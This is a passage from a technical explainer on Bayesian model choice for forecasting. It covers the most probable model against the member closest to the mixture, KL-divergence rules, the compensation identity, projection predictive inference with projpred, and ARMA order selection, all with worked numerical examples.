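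Duplicates can distort the mixture too. If the forecaster gives all four entries on the list the same prior probability, the two versions of A have a combined weight of 0.57, and the mixture's probability of low growth rises from 0.48 to 0.60. The forecaster can prevent this by dividing the prior probability among the duplicates, but that makes it less likely that one of them will be the modal model.

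Substitutes among explanatory variables are harder to spot than exact copies. Ley and Steel look for them by comparing the total probability of the models that contain both variables in a pair with that of the models that contain only one. Suppose the models with one measure of schooling have a total probability of 0.50, those with another measure have 0.45, and those with both have 0.05. The ratio is then 0.05 to 0.85, so the two measures are nearly always alternatives. A regression with ten variables, each with one close substitute, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nearly equivalent versions, and any one of them may have only a thousandth of their combined probability.

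Near-duplicates of the true model also make the modal forecast converge more slowly. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, consider a fair coin and alternatives with heads probabilities of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each halving the distance to 0.5. With 2ᴺ equally probable coins, including the fair one, the modal forecast's total squared error is at least (2ᴺ − 5)/84. For N = 20, or about a million coins, this is more than 12,000, while the mixture's total can't exceed 14. Doubling the fair coin's prior probability relative to the others makes little difference, because the error comes from how closely the false models cluster around the true one. If equally weighted models are not too close together, the limit on the modal forecast's total error is comparable to the mixture's.

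These totals make the problem look worse than it is for most users. The twentieth rival has a probability of heads of about 0.5000005. Telling it apart from a fair coin takes trillions of tosses, which matters if the goal is to find the true model, but mistaking one for the other does almost no harm in any single forecast. Poland and Hutter show that the expected squared error after n tosses falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. The huge total consists mostly of tiny errors in the distant future.

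### Vague priors

The most probable model can also change because of a choice that barely affects forecasts. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a model with a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. The parameter has a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, which is practically flat over that range. Raising the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 would keep the prior practically flat there but divide the model's probability by roughly 10 or 100.

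This happens because the marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior. A prior ten times as wide has a tenth of the density near the values that fit the data, so the average falls to about a tenth. The forecasts depend on the parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data, and these hardly change. If the data alone give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, widening the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 moves the posterior mean from 0.4996 to 0.5000, while the marginal likelihood falls by a factor of almost exactly 100.

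If the forecaster in the growth example widens such a prior in Model A by a factor of ten, A's marginal likelihood falls from 0.008 to 0.0008. Its weight drops from 0.40 to 0.06, and Model B becomes the modal model with a weight of 0.55. A user who receives only the modal model sees the probability of low growth fall from 0.90 to 0.30. The mixture's probability of low growth also falls, from 0.48 to 0.24. But the mixture changes gradually as the prior widens, whereas the modal model switches from A to B when the prior is only about 14 per cent wider.

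If every model contains the same parameter with the same prior, widening the prior has about the same effect on all of them and barely changes the weights. The danger is in parameters that only some models have, and it grows with the number of those parameters. In growth regressions, Ley and Steel use a prior with a constant, g, where a smaller g means a wider prior. Each extra variable multiplies a model's marginal likelihood by √(g/(1 + g)), before any gain from a better fit. Ley and Steel set g to one over the larger of the number of countries (72) and the square of the number of possible variables (41² = 1,681), so the multiplier is about 1/41. It would be about 1/8.5 if g were one over the number of countries. For two models whose sizes differ by five variables, switching between these conventions changes the ratio of their marginal likelihoods by a factor of about 2,500, apart from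 its effect on fit.

Piironen and Vehtari argue that a prior should express what the forecaster believes, and that choosing a prior is a separate task from choosing a model. Few people who pick a prior standard deviation of 1,000 to be safe think the parameter is probably in the hundreds. A forecaster who can't decide between two reasonable prior widths can calculate the model weights under both and check whether the same model has the highest weight.

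## Which model in the set is closest to the mixture?

The closest-member rule uses the models' forecasts as well as their weights, so in the growth example it selects Model B rather than Model A, the most probable model.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose the mixture p expresses what the forecaster believes about next year's growth, and the forecast will earn the log score. By the definition of KL divergence, the expected score from issuing model k is

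Σ_y p(y) log pₖ(y) = Σ_y p(y) log p(y) − KL(p‖pₖ)

The sum on the right-hand side is the mixture's own expected score, which does not depend on which model the forecaster issues. Therefore, the model with the highest expected score is the one with the smallest divergence from the mixture.

San Martini and Spezzaferri proposed this rule in *A predictive model selection criterion* (1984). Piironen and Vehtari trace the general approach to Lindley, who in 1968 judged smaller regressions against one that used every variable, and measured the difference by squared error. San Martini and Spezzaferri judged models against the Bayesian model average and measured the difference by KL divergence.

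A regression's forecast depends on the values of its explanatory variables, so the divergence does too. In Vehtari and Ojanen's version, the forecaster calculates the expected score at each set of values in the data and takes the average. Some critics object that the mixture is a sensible standard only if one of the models is true. Vehtari and Ojanen reply that the mixture only needs to be rich enough to describe the forecaster's beliefs.

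The growth example gives these results, in nats, the units that go with natural logarithms:

| | Weight | Expected log score | KL from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | | −1.041 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.40 | −1.651 | 0.610 |
| Model B | 0.35 | −1.123 | 0.082 |
| Model C | 0.25 | −1.826 | 0.785 |

B is by far the closest to the mixture. Its divergence of 0.082 means that the probability it assigns to the actual outcome is on average (geometric mean) e^−0.082, or 92 per cent, of the mixture's. For A the figure is 54 per cent.

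A scores 1.10 more than B if growth is low, but 1.83 less if growth is middling and 2.30 less if it is high, so A's expected score under the mixture's probabilities is 0.53 lower than B's.

### Averaging over the models that might be true

A forecaster could also approach the problem without mentioning the mixture. If model j is true and the forecaster issues model k, the expected loss of log score is KL(pⱼ‖pₖ). Nobody knows which model is true, so the forecaster averages this loss over the possibilities and picks the model with the smallest average:

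Σⱼ wⱼ KL(pⱼ‖pₖ)

This always leads to the same choice as the closest-member rule. To prove it, write log(pⱼ/pₖ) as log(pⱼ/p) + log(p/pₖ). The average loss is then

Σⱼ wⱼ Σ_y pⱼ(y) log [pⱼ(y) / p(y)] + Σⱼ wⱼ Σ_y pⱼ(y) log [p(y) / pₖ(y)]

The part before the plus sign doesn't involve k. Call it J. In the part after it, the logarithm doesn't involve j, so we can add up the wⱼpⱼ(y), which gives p(y). What remains is KL(p‖pₖ), and so

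Σⱼ wⱼ KL(pⱼ‖pₖ) = KL(p‖pₖ) + J

In the growth example, the average losses are 0.927 for A, 0.399 for B and 1.102 for C. Each loss is 0.317 more than that model's divergence from the mixture.

Information theorists call this result the compensation identity, as does *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020). *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes that it holds on any measurable space, so it also applies to continuous outcomes. The constant J is the general Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the models disagree. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) expresses it as the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the models, where entropy is the expected log score with its sign reversed. Here that is 1.041 − 0.724 = 0.317. Even a forecaster who issues the mixture expects to score this much worse than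 one who knows which model is true.

Terejanu, Oliver and Simmons (2011), in *Application of Predictive Model Selection to Coupled Models*, start from the more detailed assumption that the truth is one of the models with one particular set of parameter values. They average the loss over both the unknown parameters and the unknown model, and get the same rule. The uncertainty about the parameters only adds to the constant.

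### How much weight the modal model needs

With two models, A with weight w and B with weight 1 − w, the average loss has only one term. Issuing A costs KL(B‖A) if B is true and nothing if A is true. A is therefore the closest member only if

w KL(A‖B) > (1 − w) KL(B‖A)

The same condition follows from a lemma in *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), which states the identity for two distributions. Terejanu and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product: A is closer to the mixture than B if the prior odds in A's favour, multiplied by the ratio of A's marginal likelihood to B's and by KL(A‖B)/KL(B‖A), are more than one. Choosing the most probable model leaves out the last ratio, which compares the loss from choosing B when A is true with the loss from choosing A when B is true.

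Suppose the forecaster in the growth example drops Model C and rescales the other weights to 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B. KL(A‖B) is 0.796 and KL(B‖A) is 1.047, so A would need a weight above 1.047/(0.796 + 1.047) = 0.57 to be closest to the mixture. B is therefore still the closest member, although it is less probable than A. Clyde and Iversen observed that under squared error, the less probable of two models can't be the closest.

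With all three models, A needs even more weight to overtake B. If A is true, it scores 0.796 higher than B on average. If B is true, A scores 1.047 lower, and if C is true, 1.921 lower. With the weights of B and C kept in the ratio 7 to 5, A's average shortfall when it is false is (7 × 1.047 + 5 × 1.921)/12 = 1.411. A therefore overtakes B only when its weight w satisfies 0.796w > 1.411(1 − w), which requires a weight of about 0.64. A becomes the most probable model at a weight of about 0.37. The two rules disagree between 0.37 and 0.64, including at weights above 0.5, where A is more probable than B and C combined.

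Terejanu and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in a simulation of a mass on a spring, pushed by a force that fades over time. They wanted to predict the maximum speed of the mass. The data were enough to identify the right model of the spring, but the researchers had deliberately left the right model of the force out of the set. The more probable of the two remaining force models had a weight of 0.56 and a divergence of 1.64 from the mixture. The other had a weight of 0.44 but was closer to the mixture, with a divergence of 0.62. The true speed fell in the tail of the closer model's forecast and outside the range of the more probable model's forecast.

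That is a single simulated case, and the closest member merely did less badly in it. When the researchers also left out the right model of the spring, both rules selected the same model, and every forecast, including the mixture, gave the true speed a very low probability.

### Normal forecasts

The rule is especially simple when every model's forecast is a normal distribution with the same variance σ². The logarithm of such a density is a constant minus (y − μₖ)²/2σ². Under the mixture, the expected value of (y − μₖ)² is Var(y) + (μ − μₖ)², where μ is the mixture's mean. The expected log score of model k is therefore

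constant − [Var(y) + (μ − μₖ)²] / 2σ²

Only (μ − μₖ)² depends on the model, so the closest model is the one whose mean is nearest the mixture's. Take three models with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and mean growth forecasts of 0, 2 and 4 per cent. The mixture's mean is 1.7 per cent, so the closest model is the one that forecasts 2 per cent. If σ is one percentage point, that model's divergence is (1.7² − 0.3²)/2 = 1.4 nats smaller than the most probable model's.

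When the variances differ, the rule tends to select the model with the wider distribution. Suppose two models have a mean of 2 per cent, but one has a standard deviation of 1 point and the other 3 points. By the condition for two models, the narrow model is closest to the mixture only if its weight is above 0.82. The average loss from using the narrow model when the wide one is true is 2.90 nats, compared with 0.65 for the opposite mistake.

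A user who wants a single number and measures loss by squared error doesn't need to consider the variances. Vehtari and Ojanen show that the expected squared error of model k's mean is Var(y) + (μ − μₖ)², where μ is the mixture's mean, whatever shape the distributions have. The model whose mean is closest to μ is therefore always best. In the growth example that is B again, with a mean of 1.80 per cent against the mixture's 1.45. A larger, separate theory covers squared error in regressions.

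### The direction of the divergence

KL(p‖pₖ) penalises a model for giving too little probability to outcomes that are fairly likely under the mixture. KL(pₖ‖p) averages over outcomes drawn from model k, so outcomes to which the model gives zero probability have no effect on it. A model can therefore have a low KL(pₖ‖p) even if it gives no probability to many outcomes that are possible under the mixture.

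Poland and Hutter's two coins, one fair and one that always lands tails, give an extreme case. After seven tails in a row, the figures are:

| | Weight | KL(p‖pₖ) | KL(pₖ‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tails | 0.992 | infinite | 0.004 |
| Fair coin | 0.008 | 0.668 | 2.085 |

The closest-member rule selects the fair coin, which has less than 1 per cent of the probability, and would still do so after a thousand tails. The reversed divergence, KL(pₖ‖p), selects the always-tails coin, which is clearly the better summary of the mixture for most purposes. But KL(p‖pₖ) follows from the log score, so an objection to choosing the fair coin is an objection to the log score rather than to the derivation.

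Ibrahim and Laud's criterion adds the divergences in both directions. Vehtari and Ojanen consider it a good measure of how much two models' predictions differ, but less useful as a measure of forecasting performance. The reverse divergence is an expectation calculated as if the candidate model were true, and the forecaster usually trusts the candidate less than the mixture. The direction doesn't change the choice in the growth example, where B's divergence is 0.082 either way.

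### Does the log score fit the decision?

A single observation can decide a comparison that uses the log score. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, compared four models of where cuts and holes appear on shoe soles. Two of the models gave practically no probability to damage on parts of the sole that don't touch the ground, but one of the 625 marks in the data was there. These two models did worse under the log score than the ones that ignored contact with the ground, mostly because of that one mark. They did better than those models under scores that limit the penalty for giving a very low probability to what happened.

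The alternative scores have a setting, β. For β greater than 1, a forecast q earns

q(y)^(β−1) / (β − 1) − (1/β) Σ_z q(z)^β

when the outcome is y. The part that depends on the outcome stays finite even if q(y) is zero. As β approaches 1 the comparison becomes the same as under the log score, and β = 2 gives a version of the quadratic score, for which the closest member has the smallest sum of squared differences from the mixture's probabilities. With the two coins, this selects the always-tails coin. In the growth example it still selects B, with a sum of 0.064 against 0.269 for A and 0.288 for C.

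Choi and colleagues also compared models of how a bacterium's growth rate varies with temperature. Under the log score, a model made of two straight lines did better than a smooth curve, by 16.1 with a standard error of 7.7, but the curve did better at every β above 1 that they tried. Three of the 85 observations accounted for 21 per cent of the total absolute difference between the two models under the log score. In all these tests they scored the models on held-out data, not against a mixture, and refitted every model for each β. The log score is just as sensitive to near-zero probabilities when models are scored against a mixture.

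Choi and colleagues prove a version of the compensation identity for a large family of scores that includes all of these. They apply it to averages over a model's parameters, but the same algebra works for a weighted list of models. The member with the lowest average loss over the models that might be true is therefore still the one closest to the mixture, though the measure of closeness depends on the score.

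If the user knows what mistakes will cost, the forecaster can use those costs directly. Let L(a, y) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y, and let aₖ be the best action for someone who believes model k. The best model to hand over is the one with the smallest

Σ_y p(y) L(aₖ, y)

A firm might lose £3 million if it expands before low growth and £2 million if it fails to expand before middle or high growth. Under the mixture, expanding costs an expected £1.43 million and waiting £1.05 million, so the firm should wait. It would also wait if it used Model A, which gives low growth a probability of 0.90. If it used Model B, which gives low growth a probability of 0.30, it would expand and lose an extra £0.39 million on average. Model A, the modal model, is therefore the better choice for this firm, even though its divergence from the mixture is more than seven times Model B's.

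For the firm in the earlier example, failing to expand was the costlier mistake, and the right decision was to expand. B and C would both lead it to expand, but A would not, even though A is closer to the mixture than C. A model leads the firm to the same decision as the mixture when both give probabilities on the same side of the threshold at which the firm changes its decision.

Vehtari and Ojanen recommend measuring the real costs and benefits wherever possible. They cite work on health policy that put a monetary value on the accuracy of mortality predictions and the cost of collecting the data. They also allow a term that rewards simpler models. Often a forecaster doesn't know the costs, or serves many users whose costs differ.

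The log score is a reasonable default in those cases because a small divergence limits the extra loss for any user whose losses are bounded. Pinsker's inequality, which *Strongly Convex Divergences* sharpens, implies that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). If losses lie between 0 and 1, relying on a model instead of the mixture therefore adds at most √(2 KL) to the expected loss. This limit is 0.40 for B, while A's weight gives a limit of 0.60 for A, so a forecaster who doesn't know the user's losses can give a stronger guarantee for B.

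### Single horizons and whole paths

Many forecasts cover several periods. A forecaster can compare each model with the mixture one period at a time and add up the divergences, or compare the probabilities of whole paths. Suppose growth in each of the next two quarters can be good or bad, and there are three new models:

| | Weight | Good, good | Good, bad | Bad, good | Bad, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
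| Upbeat | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Gloomy | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Coin toss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mixture | | 0.405 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.395 |

In either quarter taken alone, the mixture gives good growth a probability of 0.505. The coin-toss model gives 0.50, the upbeat model 0.60 and the gloomy model 0.40. Judged one quarter at a time, the coin-toss model is very close to the mixture. Its divergence, summed over the two quarters, is 0.0001, compared with 0.037 for the upbeat model and 0.045 for the gloomy one.

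The coin-toss model is furthest from the mixture on whole paths, with a divergence of 0.193, compared with 0.062 for the upbeat model and 0.067 for the gloomy one. The mixture gives an 80 per cent chance that the two quarters will be alike, but the coin-toss model gives only 50 per cent. Judging the quarters separately hides this error. *Scan-Parallel Variational Inference for event-driven Latent Jump Models* (2026) likewise points out that scores that treat each time separately don't penalise a model for generating incoherent paths.

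The two methods can disagree only if some of the models link one period to another. If every model treats the periods as independent, the log score of a path is the sum of the scores for its periods, so both methods rank the models in the same order. The mixture itself still links the periods, because an outcome that favours one model in the first period makes that model's forecast for the next period more credible, but this does not make the two rankings differ.

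Which method to use depends on what the user will do with the forecast. A shop that orders stock every quarter needs good forecasts for single quarters, so the coin-toss model would suit it. A lender whose borrowers can survive one bad quarter but not two needs the probability of two in a row. That probability is 0.395 under the mixture, 0.35 under the upbeat model and 0.25 under the coin-toss model. A user who cares only about the total over all periods can compare the models' distributions for that total. The forecaster then has to simulate whole paths, because drawing each period from a separate forecast would discard the links between periods, as *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025) warns in a study of people's repeated choices.

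Scoring several periods together may help even when the user needs only the next one. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, simulated data in which each value depended on earlier ones, then used held-out data to choose between two models. As the dependence grew stronger, scoring each point separately selected the worse model more often, while scoring the points jointly was hardly affected. The errors arose because limited data made the estimated scores noisy. A forecaster who can calculate the divergence from a known mixture doesn't have this problem, so the finding is a reason for care when comparing models on past data, not a general argument for scoring whole paths.

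The weights also favour models that forecast well one step ahead. Lavine, Lindon and West (2019), in *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models*, point out that a model's marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to each observation one step ahead. A model can therefore have a large weight and still forecast very badly two years ahead, in which case the mixture is a poor standard for two-year forecasts. They suggest making each weight proportional to the model's prior probability times e^(τs), where s is the model's past score on the forecasting task of interest, such as forecasting a whole path, and τ sets how strongly the score counts. With τ = 1 and the log score for one-step forecasts, this gives the usual posterior probabilities.

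## Can one model be refitted to imitate the mixture?

A single model can often come much closer to the mixture if the forecaster resets its parameters. The closest-member rule keeps the parameters fitted to the data, so it can only choose among existing forecasts. A refitted projection instead fits the model's parameters to the mixture's predictions. It usually loses less log score than the closest member, but its most likely outcome may be improbable under the mixture.

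### Training on predictions instead of data

An ordinary maximum likelihood fit chooses the parameters θ that give the observed outcomes the highest average log probability. A projection replaces the observed outcomes with those the mixture predicts, and chooses the θ that maximises

Σ_y p(y) log q(y | θ)

This sum is a constant minus KL(p‖q), so the best θ minimizes the divergence from the mixture. Snelson and Ghahramani (2005), in *Compact approximations to Bayesian predictive distributions*, describe a direct way to find it. The forecaster simulates many outcomes from the mixture (their "fake data") and fits the single model to them as if they were real.

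In the earlier recession example, a single refitted model can reproduce the mixture's forecast exactly. When the warning indicator was on, the two equally weighted models had log-odds of −4 + b, with b = 0 in one and b = 4 in the other, which gave probabilities of 1.8 and 50 per cent. The mixture's probability was their average, 26 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.05. A projection sets −4 + b equal to −1.05, so the refitted model has b = 2.95.

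In a regression the forecast depends on the explanatory variables, so the forecaster minimises the average divergence over the values of those variables in the data. Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari (2020), in *Projective inference in high-dimensional problems*, show that for linear, logistic and similar regressions the forecaster can do this with the usual maximum likelihood fit, after replacing each observed outcome with the reference model's mean prediction. Statisticians call this "fitting to the fit". The reference model can be a mixture, a regression with every variable, or another kind of model, such as a neural network.

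The refitting ignores the real outcomes because they contain noise, and a search through many variables will find some that match the noise by chance. Piironen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated outcome made of a hidden signal and an equal amount of noise. Of the 500 possible predictors, 150 are related to the signal, and each of these has a correlation of 0.71 with the signal but only 0.50 with the outcome. With 30 observations, correlation with the reference model's predictions separated the relevant predictors from the rest much better than correlation with the outcome did. This works only if the reference model has captured a good part of the signal.

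Dupuis and Robert (2003) point out in *Variable selection in qualitative models via an entropic explanatory power* that the smaller models also need no priors of their own, because the projection supplies their parameters. This removes one way for a vague prior to change which model is chosen, but if the reference model is a Bayesian model average, vague priors can still distort its weights.

### Matching moments

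For many standard distributions, the projection has a simple form. The normal, Poisson and binomial distributions, among others, are exponential families, whose probabilities or densities can take the form

q(y | θ) = h(y) exp[θ · T(y) − A(θ)]

Here T(y) is a list of quantities calculated from the outcome, such as y and y² for the normal distribution, and A(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The expected log score under the mixture is then

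θ · E_p[T(y)] − A(θ) + constant

The derivative of A(θ) is the expected value of T(y) under q, and A is convex, so the score is highest where

E_q[T(y)] = E_p[T(y)]

A normal projection therefore has the same mean and variance as the mixture, and a Poisson projection has the same mean.

Suppose two models, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, forecast inflation next year. Their forecasts are normal distributions with means of 2 and 6 per cent, and both have a variance of 1. The mixture's mean is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, and its variance is 1 + 0.6 × 1.6² + 0.4 × 2.4² = 4.84. The projection is the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

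| | Mean | Variance | KL from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 1 | 2.59 |
| Second model | 6 | 1 | 4.19 |
| Only the mean refitted | 3.6 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Mean and variance refitted | 3.6 | 4.84 | 0.17 |

The projection is far closer to the mixture than either model is. On average (geometric mean), its density at the actual outcome is 84 per cent of the mixture's, compared with 8 per cent for the closest member. If the projection's family includes every member, the projection can never be further from the mixture than the closest member is, because the forecaster could choose that member's parameters.

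The projection has the same mean and variance as the mixture, and its central 90 per cent interval, from about 0 to 7.2 per cent inflation, contains 94 per cent of the mixture's probability. But it does not represent the mixture's shape well. The projection's density is highest at 3.6 per cent inflation, in the dip between the mixture's two humps, where it is 0.181 and the mixture's is only 0.076. The probability that inflation will be within one percentage point of 3.6 per cent is 35 per cent under the projection and 19 per cent under the mixture. Falling prices are also more than three times as likely under the projection, at 5.1 per cent compared with 1.4 per cent.

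So the projection suits a user who needs a reasonable spread of probabilities from one simple formula. It would mislead someone who wants a typical future to plan for, since neither model expects inflation of 3.6 per cent. That user would do better to use one of the original models, or preferably both. The problem is less serious when the models agree more closely. If their means were no more than two standard deviations apart, the mixture would have only one peak, whatever the weights.

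### Projecting one draw at a time

The inflation models had known parameters, but a fitted model's parameters are uncertain. *Model choice in generalized linear models* (Goutis and Robert, 1998) deals with this by projecting each possible parameter value of the full model separately. Dupuis and Robert turned the idea into a method for choosing variables. *Bayesian projection approaches to variable selection and exploring model uncertainty* (Nott and Leng, 2009) describes this method in detail. The method works as follows.

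1. Draw a set of parameter values from the reference model's posterior distribution. If the reference model is a mixture, first draw a model with probability equal to its weight, and then draw that model's parameters.
2. For each smaller model, find the parameters that bring its predictions closest to the predictions implied by the draw.
3. Repeat for many draws and average the divergences. Call the average for model M δ(M).
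4. Calculate the relative explanatory power, 1 − δ(M)/δ(M₀), where M₀ is the model with no explanatory variables.
5. Choose the smallest model whose explanatory power is above a threshold, such as 90 per cent. If several models of that size qualify, take the one with the smallest average divergence.

For example, a reference model might predict growth from schooling and investment, with normal errors of variance 1. Schooling has a variance of 4 across countries. Investment is 0.6 units higher on average for each extra unit of schooling, with a variance of 2 around that line. In one draw, the coefficients on schooling and investment are 0.2 and 0.5.

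Projecting this draw onto schooling alone gives a coefficient of 0.5, as in the earlier regression that left out investment. The variation in investment that schooling doesn't predict becomes noise. Nott and Leng show that the projected error variance is the original variance plus the average squared gap between the two models' predictions. Here that is 1 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.5. Their formula for the divergence then reduces to half the logarithm of the ratio of the projected variance to the original, or ½ log 1.5 = 0.203.

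Suppose a second draw has coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4. A real analysis would use hundreds of draws or more, but two are enough to show the calculation.

| Variables kept | Divergence, first draw | Divergence, second draw | Average | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.455 | 0.457 | 0% |
| Schooling | 0.203 | 0.139 | 0.171 | 63% |
| Investment | 0.044 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 85% |
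| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With a threshold of 80 per cent the method keeps only investment, and with 90 per cent it keeps both variables. The chosen model's forecast is the average of its predictive distributions over all the projected draws.

Projected coefficients are as easy to misread as those of any regression that leaves out a variable. The 0.5 on schooling, for example, includes the effect of investment. McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) also warn about the limits of projected parameters in causal work in *Robust and efficient projection predictive inference*.

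Nott and Leng also propose a version that doesn't fix the variables in advance. It penalises the total size of the coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero, and the variables dropped can differ from draw to draw. The share of draws that keep a variable gives some idea of how strongly the reference model supports it. Piironen and colleagues object that this doesn't select variables in the sense they want, because it doesn't produce a single short list of inputs for a user who needs one.

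### One parameter value or many

Snelson and Ghahramani begin with the simpler option of finding the one parameter value whose predictions are closest to the whole predictive distribution. The difference from projecting draw by draw is easy to miss but can be large.

In the inflation example, 60 per cent of the draws from the mixture are of the first model and 40 per cent are of the second. Both models are already normal distributions, so projecting each draw onto the normal family changes nothing. The average divergence is zero, and averaging the projected forecasts gives back the original mixture with both its humps. Fitting one parameter value to the whole mixture instead gives the single wide hump centred on 3.6 per cent. Projecting draw by draw finds one form of model, but the forecaster may still have to keep many parameter values. A user who wants an equation with fixed coefficients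 needs to fit one parameter value to the whole mixture.

A single parameter value also loses the dependence between periods. Suppose the recession indicator stays on for two years and each model treats the years as independent. The mixture gives a recession in both years a probability of (0.018² + 0.5²)/2, or 12.5 per cent. The equation with b = 2.95 matches the mixture in each year but gives a recession in both a probability of only 0.26², or 6.7 per cent. Its figure is lower because, with b fixed, a recession in the first year no longer counts as evidence for the more pessimistic model, and so doesn't raise the probability of a recession in the second.

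Snelson and Ghahramani think a single parameter value is often unsuitable, because averaging over parameters tends to produce a distribution too complicated for one model of the original type to match. They prefer to keep a few parameter values, chosen together so that their average forecast is as close as possible to the full predictive distribution. In a classification example with 24 data points, ten values chosen this way were as accurate on average as about 500 random draws from the posterior.

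Piironen and colleagues offer a similar compromise. They group draws that give similar predictions into clusters and project each cluster as a whole. In one test, they projected a 30-variable classification model onto two of its variables. Ten clusters gave practically the same predictions as projecting every draw, and one cluster came very close. They recommend using one cluster while searching for good sets of variables and up to ten for the final forecasts.

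### How many variables to keep

Dupuis and Robert gave 90 per cent as an example of sufficient explanatory power, and Piironen and Vehtari used 95 per cent in their experiments. The user cannot tell from either figure how accurate the smaller model will be.

Explanatory power is measured relative to a model with no variables, so the same threshold can allow a substantial loss in one problem and a trivial loss in another. Suppose the reference model is a linear regression with known parameters and normal errors, and explains a share R² of the variance in the outcome. The divergence of the model with no variables is then ½ log[1/(1 − R²)], and a smaller model with 95 per cent of the explanatory power has an error variance (1 − R²)^(−0.05) times the reference model's. That is an increase of 26 per cent if R² is 0.99, but 0.5 per cent if R² is 0.10.

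The other reason, which Piironen and Vehtari emphasise, is that the reference model is not the truth. Suppose the true distribution of growth is normal with a mean of 2 per cent and a variance of 1. The reference model has the same variance but a mean of 2.5, and the smaller model has the same variance but a mean of 1.5. Both models have a divergence of 0.125 from the truth, so they forecast equally well. But the smaller model's divergence from the reference model is 0.5, so a forecaster who relied on explanatory power might reject it for no good reason.

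Piironen and Vehtari recommend cross-validation outside the search instead. The forecaster divides the data into, say, ten parts, sets one aside, and uses the other nine to refit the reference model and repeat the whole search for the best model with one variable, two variables and so on. The reference model and the smaller models then predict the held-out part. After repeating this for each part, the forecaster can see how the loss of log score depends on the number of variables.

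The forecaster has to repeat the search for variables in each round of cross-validation. If the forecaster searches once with all the data and cross-validates only the winners, the held-out observations will have helped choose the variables, and the scores will look too good. Piironen and colleagues strongly advise against this shortcut. Using the held-out data to choose only the number of variables, rather than the combination, also reduces the number of comparisons that chance can distort.

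Their rule for the final choice is to take the smallest model whose score is within one standard error of the reference model's. If d is the smaller model's average log score minus the reference model's, and s is the standard error of d, the condition is

d + s ≥ 0

For example, if the standard error is 0.05, a three-variable model that scores 0.04 below the reference model passes, while a two-variable model that scores 0.12 below it fails.

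This standard is lenient, because a model that only just passes has about a 16 per cent chance of being at least as good as the reference model. Standard errors are also large in small samples, so a very simple model can pass because there are too few data to reveal its faults. Piironen and Vehtari describe another option, in which a forecaster who knows how much accuracy the user would give up estimates the probability that the loss is below that amount.

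### The projpred software

Piironen and colleagues released their methods as projpred, a package for the statistical language R. In April 2023 it had more downloads than the other R packages for Bayesian variable selection, according to the survey by McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues. By then its developers had extended the method beyond standard generalised linear models.

The guide to projpred published by Stan, a Bayesian statistics software project, works through an example with 100 observations and 20 possible predictors. The best model with five predictors scored 0.11 per observation below the reference model, and the interval around that estimate lay entirely below zero. With six predictors, the score was 0.05 above the reference model's, so the guide chooses six. A user who cared more about accuracy than simplicity could have chosen seven or eight, which scored 0.13 and 0.14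 above the reference model. The package's function for selecting a size automatically also gave six, but the guide describes it as a heuristic to treat with caution.

The example divides the data into only two parts to save time. The two searches agreed on the first predictor to add but not on the second, so the number of predictors may be more reliable than the exact list.

The survey also proposes a routine that takes less work, in which the user runs one search on all the data, checks the results for signs of overfitting, and repeats the search within cross-validation only if there are any. Stan's guide treats the single search as a quick preliminary and still recommends the full procedure for the final choice. The guide's advice seems safer when data are scarce, which is when overfitting is most likely.

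### Projections of time-series models

Most of this work concerns regressions, but *Bayesian order identification of ARMA models with projection predictive inference* (McLatchie, Alonzo Matamoros and colleagues, 2022) applies it to ARMA models, a standard forecasting tool. An ARMA model predicts a series from its own recent values (the autoregressive part) and recent forecast errors (the moving-average part). The forecaster has to decide how many of each to include.

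The researchers start with a reference model that uses five past values and five past errors. They fit an autoregressive model with five past values and project it onto models with fewer. They add past values in order, starting with the most recent, so the value from four periods ago can't enter before the three more recent ones. They then do the same for the errors, using the chosen autoregressive model's residuals.

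They compared this with auto.arima, a popular program that chooses the numbers of past values and errors using a score that rewards fit to past data and penalizes each extra parameter. For each of four simulated processes, they generated 100 series of 500 observations. The projection chose much the same number of past values from one series to the next, while auto.arima's choices varied more. The projection was also more consistent in the number of errors it chose, but by a smaller margin. Across simulated and real data, the models chosen by projection forecast at least as well as auto.arima's.

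The researchers also suggest projecting a full ARMA model onto past values alone, because these are easier to work with than unobserved errors. Suppose each value of a series is this period's random shock plus half of last period's, and the shocks have a variance of 1. The best forecast from the latest value alone multiplies it by 0.5/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.4 and has an error variance of 1.05. With two past values the error variance falls to 1.012, about 1 per cent above the full model's 1. Matching the full model exactly would require infinitely many past values.

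To save computing time, the researchers chose the size of the model by leaving out one observation at a time, so the model predicted each value partly from later ones, which should worry forecasters. They argue that this is reasonable for studying the structure of a series and usually ranks models in a similar order to predicting only from the past, which they agree is the natural test for forecasting. A forecaster could use the faster method to choose a model and then check it on later data.

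### Densities, medical risks and neural networks

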